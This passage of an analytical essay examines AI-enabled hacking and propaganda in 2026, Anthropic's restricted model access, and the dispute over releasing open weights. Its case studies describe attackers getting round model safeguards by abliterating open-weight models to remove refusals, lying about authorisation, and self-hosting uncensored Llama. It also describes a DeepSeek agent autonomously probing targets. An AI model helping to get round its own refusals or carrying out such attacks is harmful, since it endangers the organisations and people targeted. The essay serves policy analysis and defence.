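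Garrity's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as minor. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

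Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. AI can also write patches for open-source software. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that the same $1.2 million run also produced a patch for every flaw it exploited in the core of the Linux operating system. But people still have to check these patches, which can introduce new flaws, and install them. The delay seems to help most where one organisation controls the code and can update its users' machines automatically.

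For users who patch slowly, early access may lead to attacks sooner. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and exploiting a known flaw takes less skill than finding a new one. Disclosure deadlines add to the pressure, and Google's team of flaw-hunters will cut its deadline to 30 days in 2028, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. So far there is little sign that Glasswing has helped attackers in this way. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity suspects that the flaws were never very useful to attackers, but users may also have patched in time, or attackers may not have tried the flaws yet.

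### Defenders without early access

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to roughly 200. In the same announcement, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools.

The comparison overstates how many people the programme leaves out. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people, so one company's fix can protect many people who never use the model. But that fix doesn't help a town council running custom-built software that no partner has examined.

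The first partners also couldn't freely share what they learned. Quartz (2026) quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, who argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms in May.

If the controls work, selective access shouldn't leave excluded defenders worse off than an unrestricted release would. A defender who needs three months to patch, for example, is exposed for three months after an unrestricted release, because attackers start at the same time. If selective access delays both by four months, the defender is still exposed for three months. But suppose attackers get around the controls after one month. The defender still can't start until month four and finishes in month seven, so it is exposed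 for six months. Excluding defenders therefore does the most harm when the controls are weak.

Anthropic's wider vetting programme, which absorbed Glasswing in October, is meant to reduce this problem. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for security teams in the lowest tier. They blocked none for teams cleared to carry out authorised attacks, and the model completed 34 of the tasks for those teams. Defenders would still need the higher clearance to test their systems the way an attacker would.

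### What a provider learns before a ban

A provider that bans an operator can keep a record of what he was doing. In September, Anthropic published case studies of hacking, fraud, influence operations and other misuse that it had disrupted since December 2025. One is about a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group was attacking, scouting or planning to attack. It also learned that the group had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, to redirect guests to the group's own servers and try to infect their devices. The group was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine.

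A victim usually sees only the attack on its own network, but the provider may also see who the attacker plans to target next and can warn them in advance. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and it published the names of the group's malware along with technical traces for defenders to look for. Sharing this information could prevent harm even if the group moved to another model the next day and worked just as well there. In that case, the ban would count as preventing no harm under the net-effect formula.

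Some of this information goes out of date quickly. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products could recognise its malware and to rebuild it until they couldn't. A description of one version might be useless a week later, although a warning about hotel Wi-Fi would stay useful for longer. Investigators also have sources other than the AI provider. Microsoft had published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi method in July. If the group had hosted its own model, investigators would still have had the evidence on victims' machines, but they wouldn't have seen its plans or the tools it hadn't yet used.

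Providers also tend to learn of misuse late. By the time Anthropic stopped GTG-20006, the group had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used an API key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks.

A provider that refuses an operator on the first day learns almost nothing about him. A provider that wants visibility therefore has reason to let suspicious customers use a model under close watch, much as Saxe proposes, but one that wants to delay misuse has reason to keep them away from it. A provider can pursue both goals by monitoring its ordinary models and reserving the strongest for vetted users. Anthropic has done roughly this, and all but one of the misuse cases in its September report involved its weaker models. The exception was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's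 answers. Distillation can help a competitor catch up sooner, so blocking it may keep that competitor behind for longer.

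## The dispute over restricting the release of open weights

Both of these views assume that companies will keep publishing the weights of strong models. If misuse moves to open-weight models when closed ones block it, governments could try to restrict the release of the most capable weights. That would hurt honest users, who presumably far outnumber the criminals. But a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late, because a developer can't take weights back once people have copied them.

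The dispute escalated in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the escalation to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models. Press reports suggested that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

### The July open letter

More than 270 companies and organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They include Google, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and OpenAI, which signed late. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories in early August. Willison thought their worry about restrictions was reasonable, given what had happened to Fable 5.

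Much of the letter is about cost and competition, but two of its arguments bear on misuse. The first is that if a handful of companies control the strongest models, each becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when its models go wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the sudden loss of Fable 5 in June had made this easy to believe.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that scrutiny by many teams will make open models safer, just as it made open-source software safer. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the break-in supports the first claim. The comparison with software is weaker, because a programmer can read open-source code and fix a bug, but finding a dangerous ability among billions of parameters is much harder. Fixing one copy of a model also doesn't change the copies criminals already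 have.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. To address these risks, they propose more testing, along with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models. Many signatories also have a commercial interest, since they sell chips, cloud services or hosting for open models. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

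He also argued that the ban officials were reportedly considering, which would forbid American businesses to use Chinese models, would do nothing about hackers or terrorists, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger hardly depends on whether the government publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse, for which he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because they are hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw.

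Amodei proposes tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The first two, if they worked, would slow Chinese developers and give defenders more time to prepare. The third comes closest to restricting open weights, because a compulsory test means little unless a model can fail it, and for the most dangerous models that could mean a ban on publishing the weights. David Sacks objected that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

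Amodei and the signatories both want testing and accept that a release is irreversible, but they disagree about what to assume until there is evidence. The signatories think wide access to strong models helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives an example from biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. A rule that required demonstrated harm would then take effect only after a pandemic had started.

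Irreversibility matters less, though, if someone else is about to publish an equivalent model. If a rival will do so in three months, holding the first model back prevents three months of misuse and three months of legitimate use, after which the situation is much the same either way. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible because the Chinese government also has reason to fear biological weapons. An agreement on hacking would probably be harder, since governments do much of the hacking themselves.

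On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai said it would voluntarily delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would use the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Most companies need far longer than two weeks to install a patch.

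### Terrorism and Chinese models

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, covers the kind of harm that worries Amodei. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work back to the decisions that caused it. The paper does this for a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI, looking for mistakes by governments, developers and the distributors who pass models on. Publishing the weights is then one of several decisions that could make an attack possible, and a developer who tests carefully can still depend on a careless distributor.

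The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Making predictions in advance is useful in a field where both sides can read almost any incident as confirming their view. But these predictions can't be tested until such an attack occurs.

In November, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made a different case in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think models are worse, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Their investigators had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the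 maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models.

Most of this is about dependence on China, but the foreword also deals with misuse. The chairs write that an American developer found GLM-5.3 comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, only five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. They add that an attacker can remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

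Their remedies fit that danger poorly. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, covers a report that proposes barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That could reduce the risk of hidden flaws in a power company's software, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. The chairs also want the United States to build cheap open-weight models, which would ease the dependence on China, but a hacker could use an equally capable American model instead. Their proposals to share threat information and strengthen defences do more about misuse, and neither requires restricting a release.

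### Lambert's test

Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects AI signed the July letter, argued in an October post on cyber risk that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. He expected that a Mythos release would have accelerated hacking but not created a new order of danger. He said that the people raising alarms had in effect made "a falsifiable prediction" of unprecedented harm to computer infrastructure, and that they were on course to be wrong.

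Lambert was right to ask for a prediction. In a second post at the end of the month, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he collected some of the warnings he had in mind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe".

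A quiet month is weak evidence against warnings like these. If pessimists expect a model like GLM-5.3 to cause four major incidents a year, at random times, their forecast implies a chance of *e*^(−4/12), or about 72 percent, of seeing none in the first month. Someone who initially considered this forecast and a forecast of no incidents equally likely should still give the pessimistic one a 42 percent chance after a quiet month, and 12 percent after six. The calculation assumes that everyone learns of an incident at once, but victims of espionage may not notice it for months.

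A bigger problem with the inference about April is that the weights of GLM-5.3 came out almost five months after Project Glasswing began. An open-weight Mythos in April would have reached attackers before the partners had done any work. A quiet September could therefore mean either that Mythos was never very dangerous or that withholding it did some good. In Lambert's favour, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in the autumn, and attackers didn't obviously rush to exploit them.

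### Black October

On 21 and 22 October, so many serious software flaws and break-ins became public that people began to call the month "Black October". The most important was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code, fixed a flaw that affected releases spanning 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

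AI played a large part in this, but the known discoveries came from defenders using closed models. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, writes that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found the PHP flaws and built working attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was working as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet.

People had also left known flaws unfixed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an audit found one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's security team couldn't agree on a fix because each option might break other software, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Work stalled and restarted for months. The danger became clear only in August 2026, after AI companies reviewed the code.

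Someone then posted about the flaws early on the forum Hacker News, apparently unaware that they were confidential, and PHP's maintainers brought the patch forward by a day. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the attack, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too soon. Attackers were already using the flaws by the time the official patch appeared. Silcock's list of that week's problems also includes Linux flaws that someone had posted in the wrong group chat.

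A ban on releasing open weights would have prevented none of this, but Black October bears on the dispute in another way. Silcock writes that AI agents can now read the changes in a new version of a program, recognise which one is a security fix, and work back from it to an attack. He thinks administrators should assume that a working attack exists as soon as anyone announces a patch. An open-weight model that trails the best closed ones may be good enough for this task, which is easier than finding new flaws. If so, attackers could use open models to exploit flaws that defenders had found with closed models, on any system where the announced patch was not yet installed. Open models' lag of several months in finding flaws would not prevent these attacks.

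The immediate damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Many organisations took their sites offline as a precaution, and *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this doesn't show they had been hacked. On 23 October the security company CrowdStrike judged that practical obstacles would probably limit widespread exploitation at first.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers with an attack built partly by AI. The same outlet's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports a break-in at a European government body that also showed signs of AI agents. The attackers gained access to password hashes and the secrets used to generate login codes. Neither report names an AI model.

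### Incidents traced to open-weight models

The clearest link to open weights comes from a separate series of attacks on South Korean banks, which came to light on 30 September. CrowdStrike found the attacker's infrastructure and described it in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), the attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese tool for automated penetration testing, mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions.

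By mid-October, Korean regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Customers seem to have been alarmed. Demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by about 3 percent in 11 days (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). The attacks caused harm on a national scale but fell well short of crippling infrastructure.

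The House chairs call South Korea "an early warning", and the bank hacks there are their best evidence, but the hacks only weakly support the case for withholding the most capable weights. The chairs report that the US standards agency NIST rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, yet the attacker did most of his work with a different one. A rule that applied only to the strongest models might have left him with his main tool. He also seems not to have hosted it himself. CrowdStrike thought he had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), in which case someone could have cut him off. The banks were also not well defended. Regulators who reviewed 555 financial firms found security deficiencies at 130.

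At the end of October, CrowdStrike linked a second campaign to ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes spies who used DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets.

| Event in autumn 2026 | Models publicly named | Who used them |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP2Shell flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | Security companies |
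| PHP2Shell attack on 25 servers | None | Suspected China-linked attacker |
| PHP2Shell break-in at a European government body | None | Unidentified attacker |
| Attacks on Korean financial firms | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 (open-weight); Grok 4.6 (closed) | Unidentified attacker, probably a Chinese speaker |
| VAPOR PANDA espionage campaign | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Espionage group |

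Investigators have traced other attacks to open-weight models, but they have not publicly traced any of the PHP2Shell attacks to one. While the models behind those attacks remain unnamed, the attacks could support either side of the dispute. A list of attacks with known models probably understates self-hosting, because no provider has a record of it. CrowdStrike could name the models in the Korean case because the attacker had left his own files exposed.

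### Lambert's revision

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he now described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

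Lambert distinguished between a flaw and an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. Lambert accepts that the consequences could be serious, but a criminal would still have to set up such a site, bring victims to it and do something with the files. This is a fair point about one exploit, but it is less reassuring about agents like those in the Korean attacks, which can also carry out several of the later steps.

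The revision changes Lambert's standard more than his conclusion. His first post tested for harm on an unprecedented scale, and no such harm clearly occurred in October. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals on 29 October because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions, but Lambert notes that the industry had suffered large thefts long before these models existed. If the standard is instead a costly rise in ordinary hacking, October's events look like much stronger evidence against him. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* had forecast such a rise, with repeated waves of AI-discovered flaws and open-weight models spreading the ability to use them. The waves of flaws have come, but the evidence that open-weight models are spreading the ability to use them is limited to two campaigns.

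### What would change their minds

The July letter's phrase "demonstrated harms" gives supporters of openness a standard, but leaves open how much harm is enough and who has to demonstrate it. An attack would count most if investigators could show that the attacker relied on downloaded weights, that closed or weaker models wouldn't have served him nearly as well, and that defenders with the same weights couldn't have stopped him. The Korean attacks meet the first condition only in part, because of the reseller, and the use of Grok casts doubt on the second. Lambert's position would be hard to maintain if a group turned out to have hosted GLM-5.3 itself and used it to break into hundreds of well-maintained systems, and he has already shifted somewhat in response to much weaker evidence.

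Amodei wants tests to decide whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he has said what evidence he would accept. One promising result would be a safeguard that still works after fine-tuning. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible step toward one. On hacking, it would also count against his view if defenders kept up for a year with attackers who had models like GLM-5.3, especially if defenders had not seen some of those models months in advance.

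Such a year might not change Garbarino and Moolenaar's minds, because much of their case doesn't depend on anyone using a Chinese model in an attack. They would still object to Chinese influence over American software and to the cost of removing it. A cheap American open-weight model that companies preferred would do more to satisfy them.

The case for compulsory testing before release is considerably stronger for biological risks than for hacking. Hackers attack constantly, so a dangerous model should cause a rise in break-ins while there is still time to respond, and such a rise may have begun in October. Years without a biological attack would be weak evidence about whether a model could help cause a pandemic, and the first clear demonstration could be a pandemic. The July signatories can therefore more reasonably ask to see damage first for hacking than for biology.

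## Campaigns already run on open-weight models

The attacks on South Korean banks show that people already run serious hacking campaigns on open-weight models, but not that controls on closed models pushed anyone to them. The attacker also used Grok, so he still had access to a closed model, and he may have picked DeepSeek because it was cheap.

### A test for displacement

In a clear case of displacement, an operator attempts a task on a closed model, the provider refuses the request or bans the account, and the operator then does the same task on another model. The order matters because a ban has little effect on an operator who had already switched models.

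Even the full sequence may not show that the block caused the switch, since operators may have other reasons to move. Open-weight models are usually cheaper. A Chinese-speaking hacker may prefer a Chinese model, and anyone planning a crime may want to keep his prompts off other people's servers. To attribute the switch to the block, an investigator has to show that the operator wouldn't have switched for these reasons alone. It would be good evidence if he kept using the closed model for tasks it still allows, because he evidently doesn't mind its price, language or logs.

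This strict test excludes the attackers Saxe has in mind, who are never blocked because they avoid closed models for fear of monitoring.

Passing the test shows only that displacement happens. It can't measure the switching share, *s*, because investigators found all the campaigns below by finding someone who was using an open-weight model, so operators who gave up after being blocked are not included.

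### The DeepSeek operator in Zhuhai

In 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw one hacker's work in unusual detail. He was a Chinese speaker in the city of Zhuhai who used the names knaithe and KnYuan. He ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer's command line, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. One instruction led the agent to start a file server in his home directory, which exposed his scripts, target lists, access keys and session logs to the open internet.

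The most detailed log, from 7 May 2026, contains no operator input after the initial task. The agent began with a program that had a known serious flaw and found 84 installations of it online. One was running a vulnerable version, but its settings prevented the attack. The agent decided that the product wasn't worth more effort, compared how widely ten other kinds of software were used, and looked for published attack code. It settled on a popular automation program with about 647,000 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Its attacks on those three also failed, because the features it needed were behind a login. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 others without success.

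The operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some with the agent and some by hand. All the break-ins Unit 42 confirmed were manual. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 could read it, so the real total may be higher.

Unit 42 still considers automated attacks of this kind "operationally viable" because targets with weaker settings would have been compromised. That is probably true, but many attacks fail because of details like these. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, which seems like a lot for a search that ended with about 40 machines.

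Some of this evidence is consistent with displacement. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies and that, after repeated attempts, it had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls "likely" led the operator to choose the most permissive model for his automated attacks.

But it is only an inference. Unit 42 says the ban came before the two companies shared information, but not when, so the operator could have been using DeepSeek for months by then.

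There is much less evidence about Claude. The operator's Claude Code history has ten entries from three sessions, and they contain only checks of the model, connection tests and one request to install software. They don't show the operator asking Claude to attack anything, or Claude refusing to.

He had also set up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and stopped it from saving conversations on his machine. No Codex logs survived there, but he had given it full access to the folders where he developed his exploits. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and his successful campaigns "notable", though it can't confirm that he used Codex for them. If he did, a closed model helped with the attacks that worked, while the open-weight model ran the ones that failed.

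He had other reasons to use DeepSeek. He had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, which suggests he was comparing products. He ran a news service about software flaws that used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially serves customers in mainland China, so he reached their tools through a proxy service, whereas he could connect to DeepSeek directly. DeepSeek would have been the convenient choice even if every model had been equally willing to help him.

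The operator used DeepSeek through its maker's online service, so this was not self-hosting either. If the block did make him switch, he went to a more permissive provider that could still impose controls on his use.

### CopyCop's change of models

The case of the Russian influence network CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is closer to a before-and-after comparison. The network publishes propaganda on websites that pose as local newspapers, broadcasters and fact-checkers. Researchers and Western officials have linked the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow. Dougan has denied running them or having any connection with Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

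The network began with closed models. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) counted more than 19,000 articles by March 2024 and found many signs that OpenAI's models had written them. The operators had left their instructions in the published text. More than 90 articles on one site included a prompt to rewrite the text as an attack on the French government from a conservative position. In late May, The New York Times' *Once a Sheriff's Deputy in Florida* (2024) reported that Dougan had used tools including ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 to fill more than 160 sites.

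Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concluded that by September 2025 the network had very likely switched to self-hosted versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the refusals removed. These versions have eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer. The network had set up at least 300 websites that year and added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages.

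The evidence that Dougan hosted his own models is fairly strong. He told French television that he did, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. The evidence about which models he used is weaker. Recorded Future named two candidates partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions of Llama.

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tested this attribution in *Propaganda Forensics*. They collected 2,646 French articles that the network published on 84 sites between December 2024 and December 2025. Leftover text from the model appeared on 50 of the sites. One article still contained a ten-point checklist on which the model had checked off condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky and presenting Vladimir Putin positively.

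To narrow down the model, they used the tendency of language models to make fewer changes when rewriting machine-written text than when rewriting human text. They had seven models rewrite the propaganda, along with articles by French journalists, and scored the similarity between each original *t*₁ and its rewrite *t*₂:

similarity = 1 − lev(*t*₁, *t*₂) / max(|*t*₁|, |*t*₂|)

Here lev is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and |*t*| is the length of a text. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing. If one of the suspected Llama models had written the propaganda, that model should score higher on the propaganda than on the journalism.

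All three Llama models did, but so did a Mistral model and another built on Mistral. The difference was largest for Mistral, which nobody had suspected. A Google model showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen showed no significant difference. Icard and colleagues conclude that the network used Llama 3 and possibly Mistral.

Their result is consistent with the switch to open-weight models but can't confirm it. All seven models they tested were small and open-weight, so the experiment can't rule out that OpenAI's models still wrote some of the articles. The journalists' articles, unlike the propaganda, were written by humans, so the similarity scores may mainly show that some language model wrote the propaganda, and much less about which one.

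### Whether a block came before CopyCop's move

The best evidence on timing is a Washington Post investigation from October 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The Post reviewed more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. They show that a GRU officer made some of his payments to Dougan after the fake news sites "began to have difficulty accessing Western artificial intelligence systems" that spring. Dougan began lobbying for a powerful server that would generate its own AI content and end his dependence on Western technology. The server was running by the summer.

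Dougan had trouble with Western models before the move, and he made it partly because he wanted to do without them. Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the Post that Dougan knew he was less likely to be detected, or cut off by outside services, if he produced more in-house.

It is less clear whether the trouble was a ban, a payment problem, or a general restriction on users in Russia. The Times was still describing the use of ChatGPT at the end of May. The Post also reports that one of Dougan's web domains was blocked that spring, but that was unrelated to AI models.

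The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, a press release from 31 December 2024, says that a Moscow institute working with the GRU built the server for a different reason, "to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block their activity". The GRU helped pay to build and maintain the server and to rent the apartment that housed it. A web host that takes down a fake newspaper would do so even if people had written every word, so the takedown isn't a control on a closed model. None of these accounts names an AI company that banned the network.

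Refusals probably weren't the problem, since the text that the network accidentally published in 2024 shows a model following instructions to portray Russia and Donald Trump favourably and NATO and the Democrats unfavourably. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for training from a Russian perspective. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model on. That plan would give him a reason to download a model even if OpenAI were willing to serve him.

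CopyCop is therefore partial evidence that controls on closed models push misuse onto self-hosted ones. It moved the same work from a closed model to a self-hosted one after some loss of access, but that loss may not have come from a provider trying to stop misuse, and Dougan had other reasons to switch.

The network doesn't seem to have lost much of its audience after the move. A researcher at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told the Post that the network's reach had grown from 37.7 million views in May 2024 to 64 million by October. Both figures appear to be running totals that start in September 2023, so the network would have averaged about 4.2 million views a month up to May and 5.3 million a month afterwards. That increase of about a quarter came in the months before a presidential election, when interest in American politics was rising anyway.

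The language model also contributed little to the most popular material. Recorded Future noted in 2024 that human-produced stories drew significant engagement, and many of the later successes were fake videos. The machine-written articles mostly made the sites look like real newspapers. A small model can write such articles well enough, so *e* was probably close to 1 for this part of the operation. It may be similarly high for other propaganda that needs a lot of passable text.

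Recorded Future thinks the uncensored models caused problems. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and some articles contained a request for more context instead of news. But the network had published similar mistakes when it used OpenAI's models, and better proofreading would have caught both sets of mistakes.

### BOSSAI

The clearest case of displacement involves a hacker in Taiwan. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes one operator who built a system of 12 AI agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis researchers found the server he worked from. It held more than 90,000 files, including his command history and the agents' conversations, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

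Commercial models helped the operator build his infrastructure but refused to find or exploit flaws. Several required proof that the work was legal and refused again when he didn't provide it. Commercial Chinese models with open weights also refused, and their replies included lectures on cybercrime law.

He then turned to "abliterated" models on local hardware. Abliteration alters a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. Acronis' summary doesn't name the models, but they must have been open-weight, because abliteration requires access to the weights. The Hacker News reports that the attacking agents ran almost entirely on these models.

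Acronis writes that the refusals "forced" him to make this change, and the details support that. He kept using commercial models for the tasks they didn't refuse, so he can't have objected very strongly to their price or their logs. The local models were less effective and short of computing power, so he probably wouldn't have used them for attacks if the commercial models hadn't refused.

He might not have had to move if he had lied more convincingly. Acronis says it isn't clear how the commercial models would have responded to a forged letter authorising the work, but lying about permission had helped the hacker in Addis Ababa stay on closed models.

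The BOSSAI agents took data from or got into systems at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. They collected emergency-dispatch records for seven districts of Taipei, including the times and street-level locations of incidents, and took data from three Thai universities and a Taiwanese lender. Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, reports that the agents attacked about 15 more organisations without a confirmed break-in. Reyes attributes the successes to default passwords, exposed systems and a familiar kind of database attack rather than new techniques.

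The agents made many mistakes. A scanning tool falsely reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's disaster-response centre. The operator had told the agents not to bother him, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. His design also left the agents unable to communicate with one another, so he had to copy text between them by hand, a problem that a better model wouldn't have fixed.

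This suggests that *e* was below 1 but well above zero. Nobody can calculate it without knowing what the same man would have done with a closed model that didn't refuse his requests. A stronger model might not have helped him much against an organisation that had left its default password in place, but it could have made a large difference against the targets that kept his agents out.

The BOSSAI campaign moved only in part, which the formula from earlier sections doesn't allow for. The attacks moved to local models, while the engineering stayed on commercial ones, where providers could still see it. A provider that refuses the attacks but leaves the account open lets the operator use a strong model to build the system that will run the weaker ones. Banning the operator would have ended that use too, and his repeated requests for help with hacking gave providers a reason to look at his account.

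### Open-weight campaigns with no known block

Many operators may use open-weight models without first being blocked by the controls on closed ones. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG and linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a GRU hacking group. Once on a victim's computer, LAMEHUG sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned commands for collecting documents and information about the machine, and the malware ran them.

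The model automated only a small part of this campaign, translating task descriptions the hackers had written in advance into commands. The hackers also didn't host the model themselves. LAMEHUG reached it through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut off the access keys. APT28 isn't known to have tried a closed model first, and may just have wanted a convenient service that was good at writing code.

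TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, from August 2026, describes another attack as "fully open source". Eight AI models had assembled the hacking tool. The phrase describes where the attackers got their components, but they may never have wanted a closed model. Counting such campaigns as displaced by controls on closed models would make those controls look much less useful than they are.

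The table compares the four cases with the most relevant evidence.

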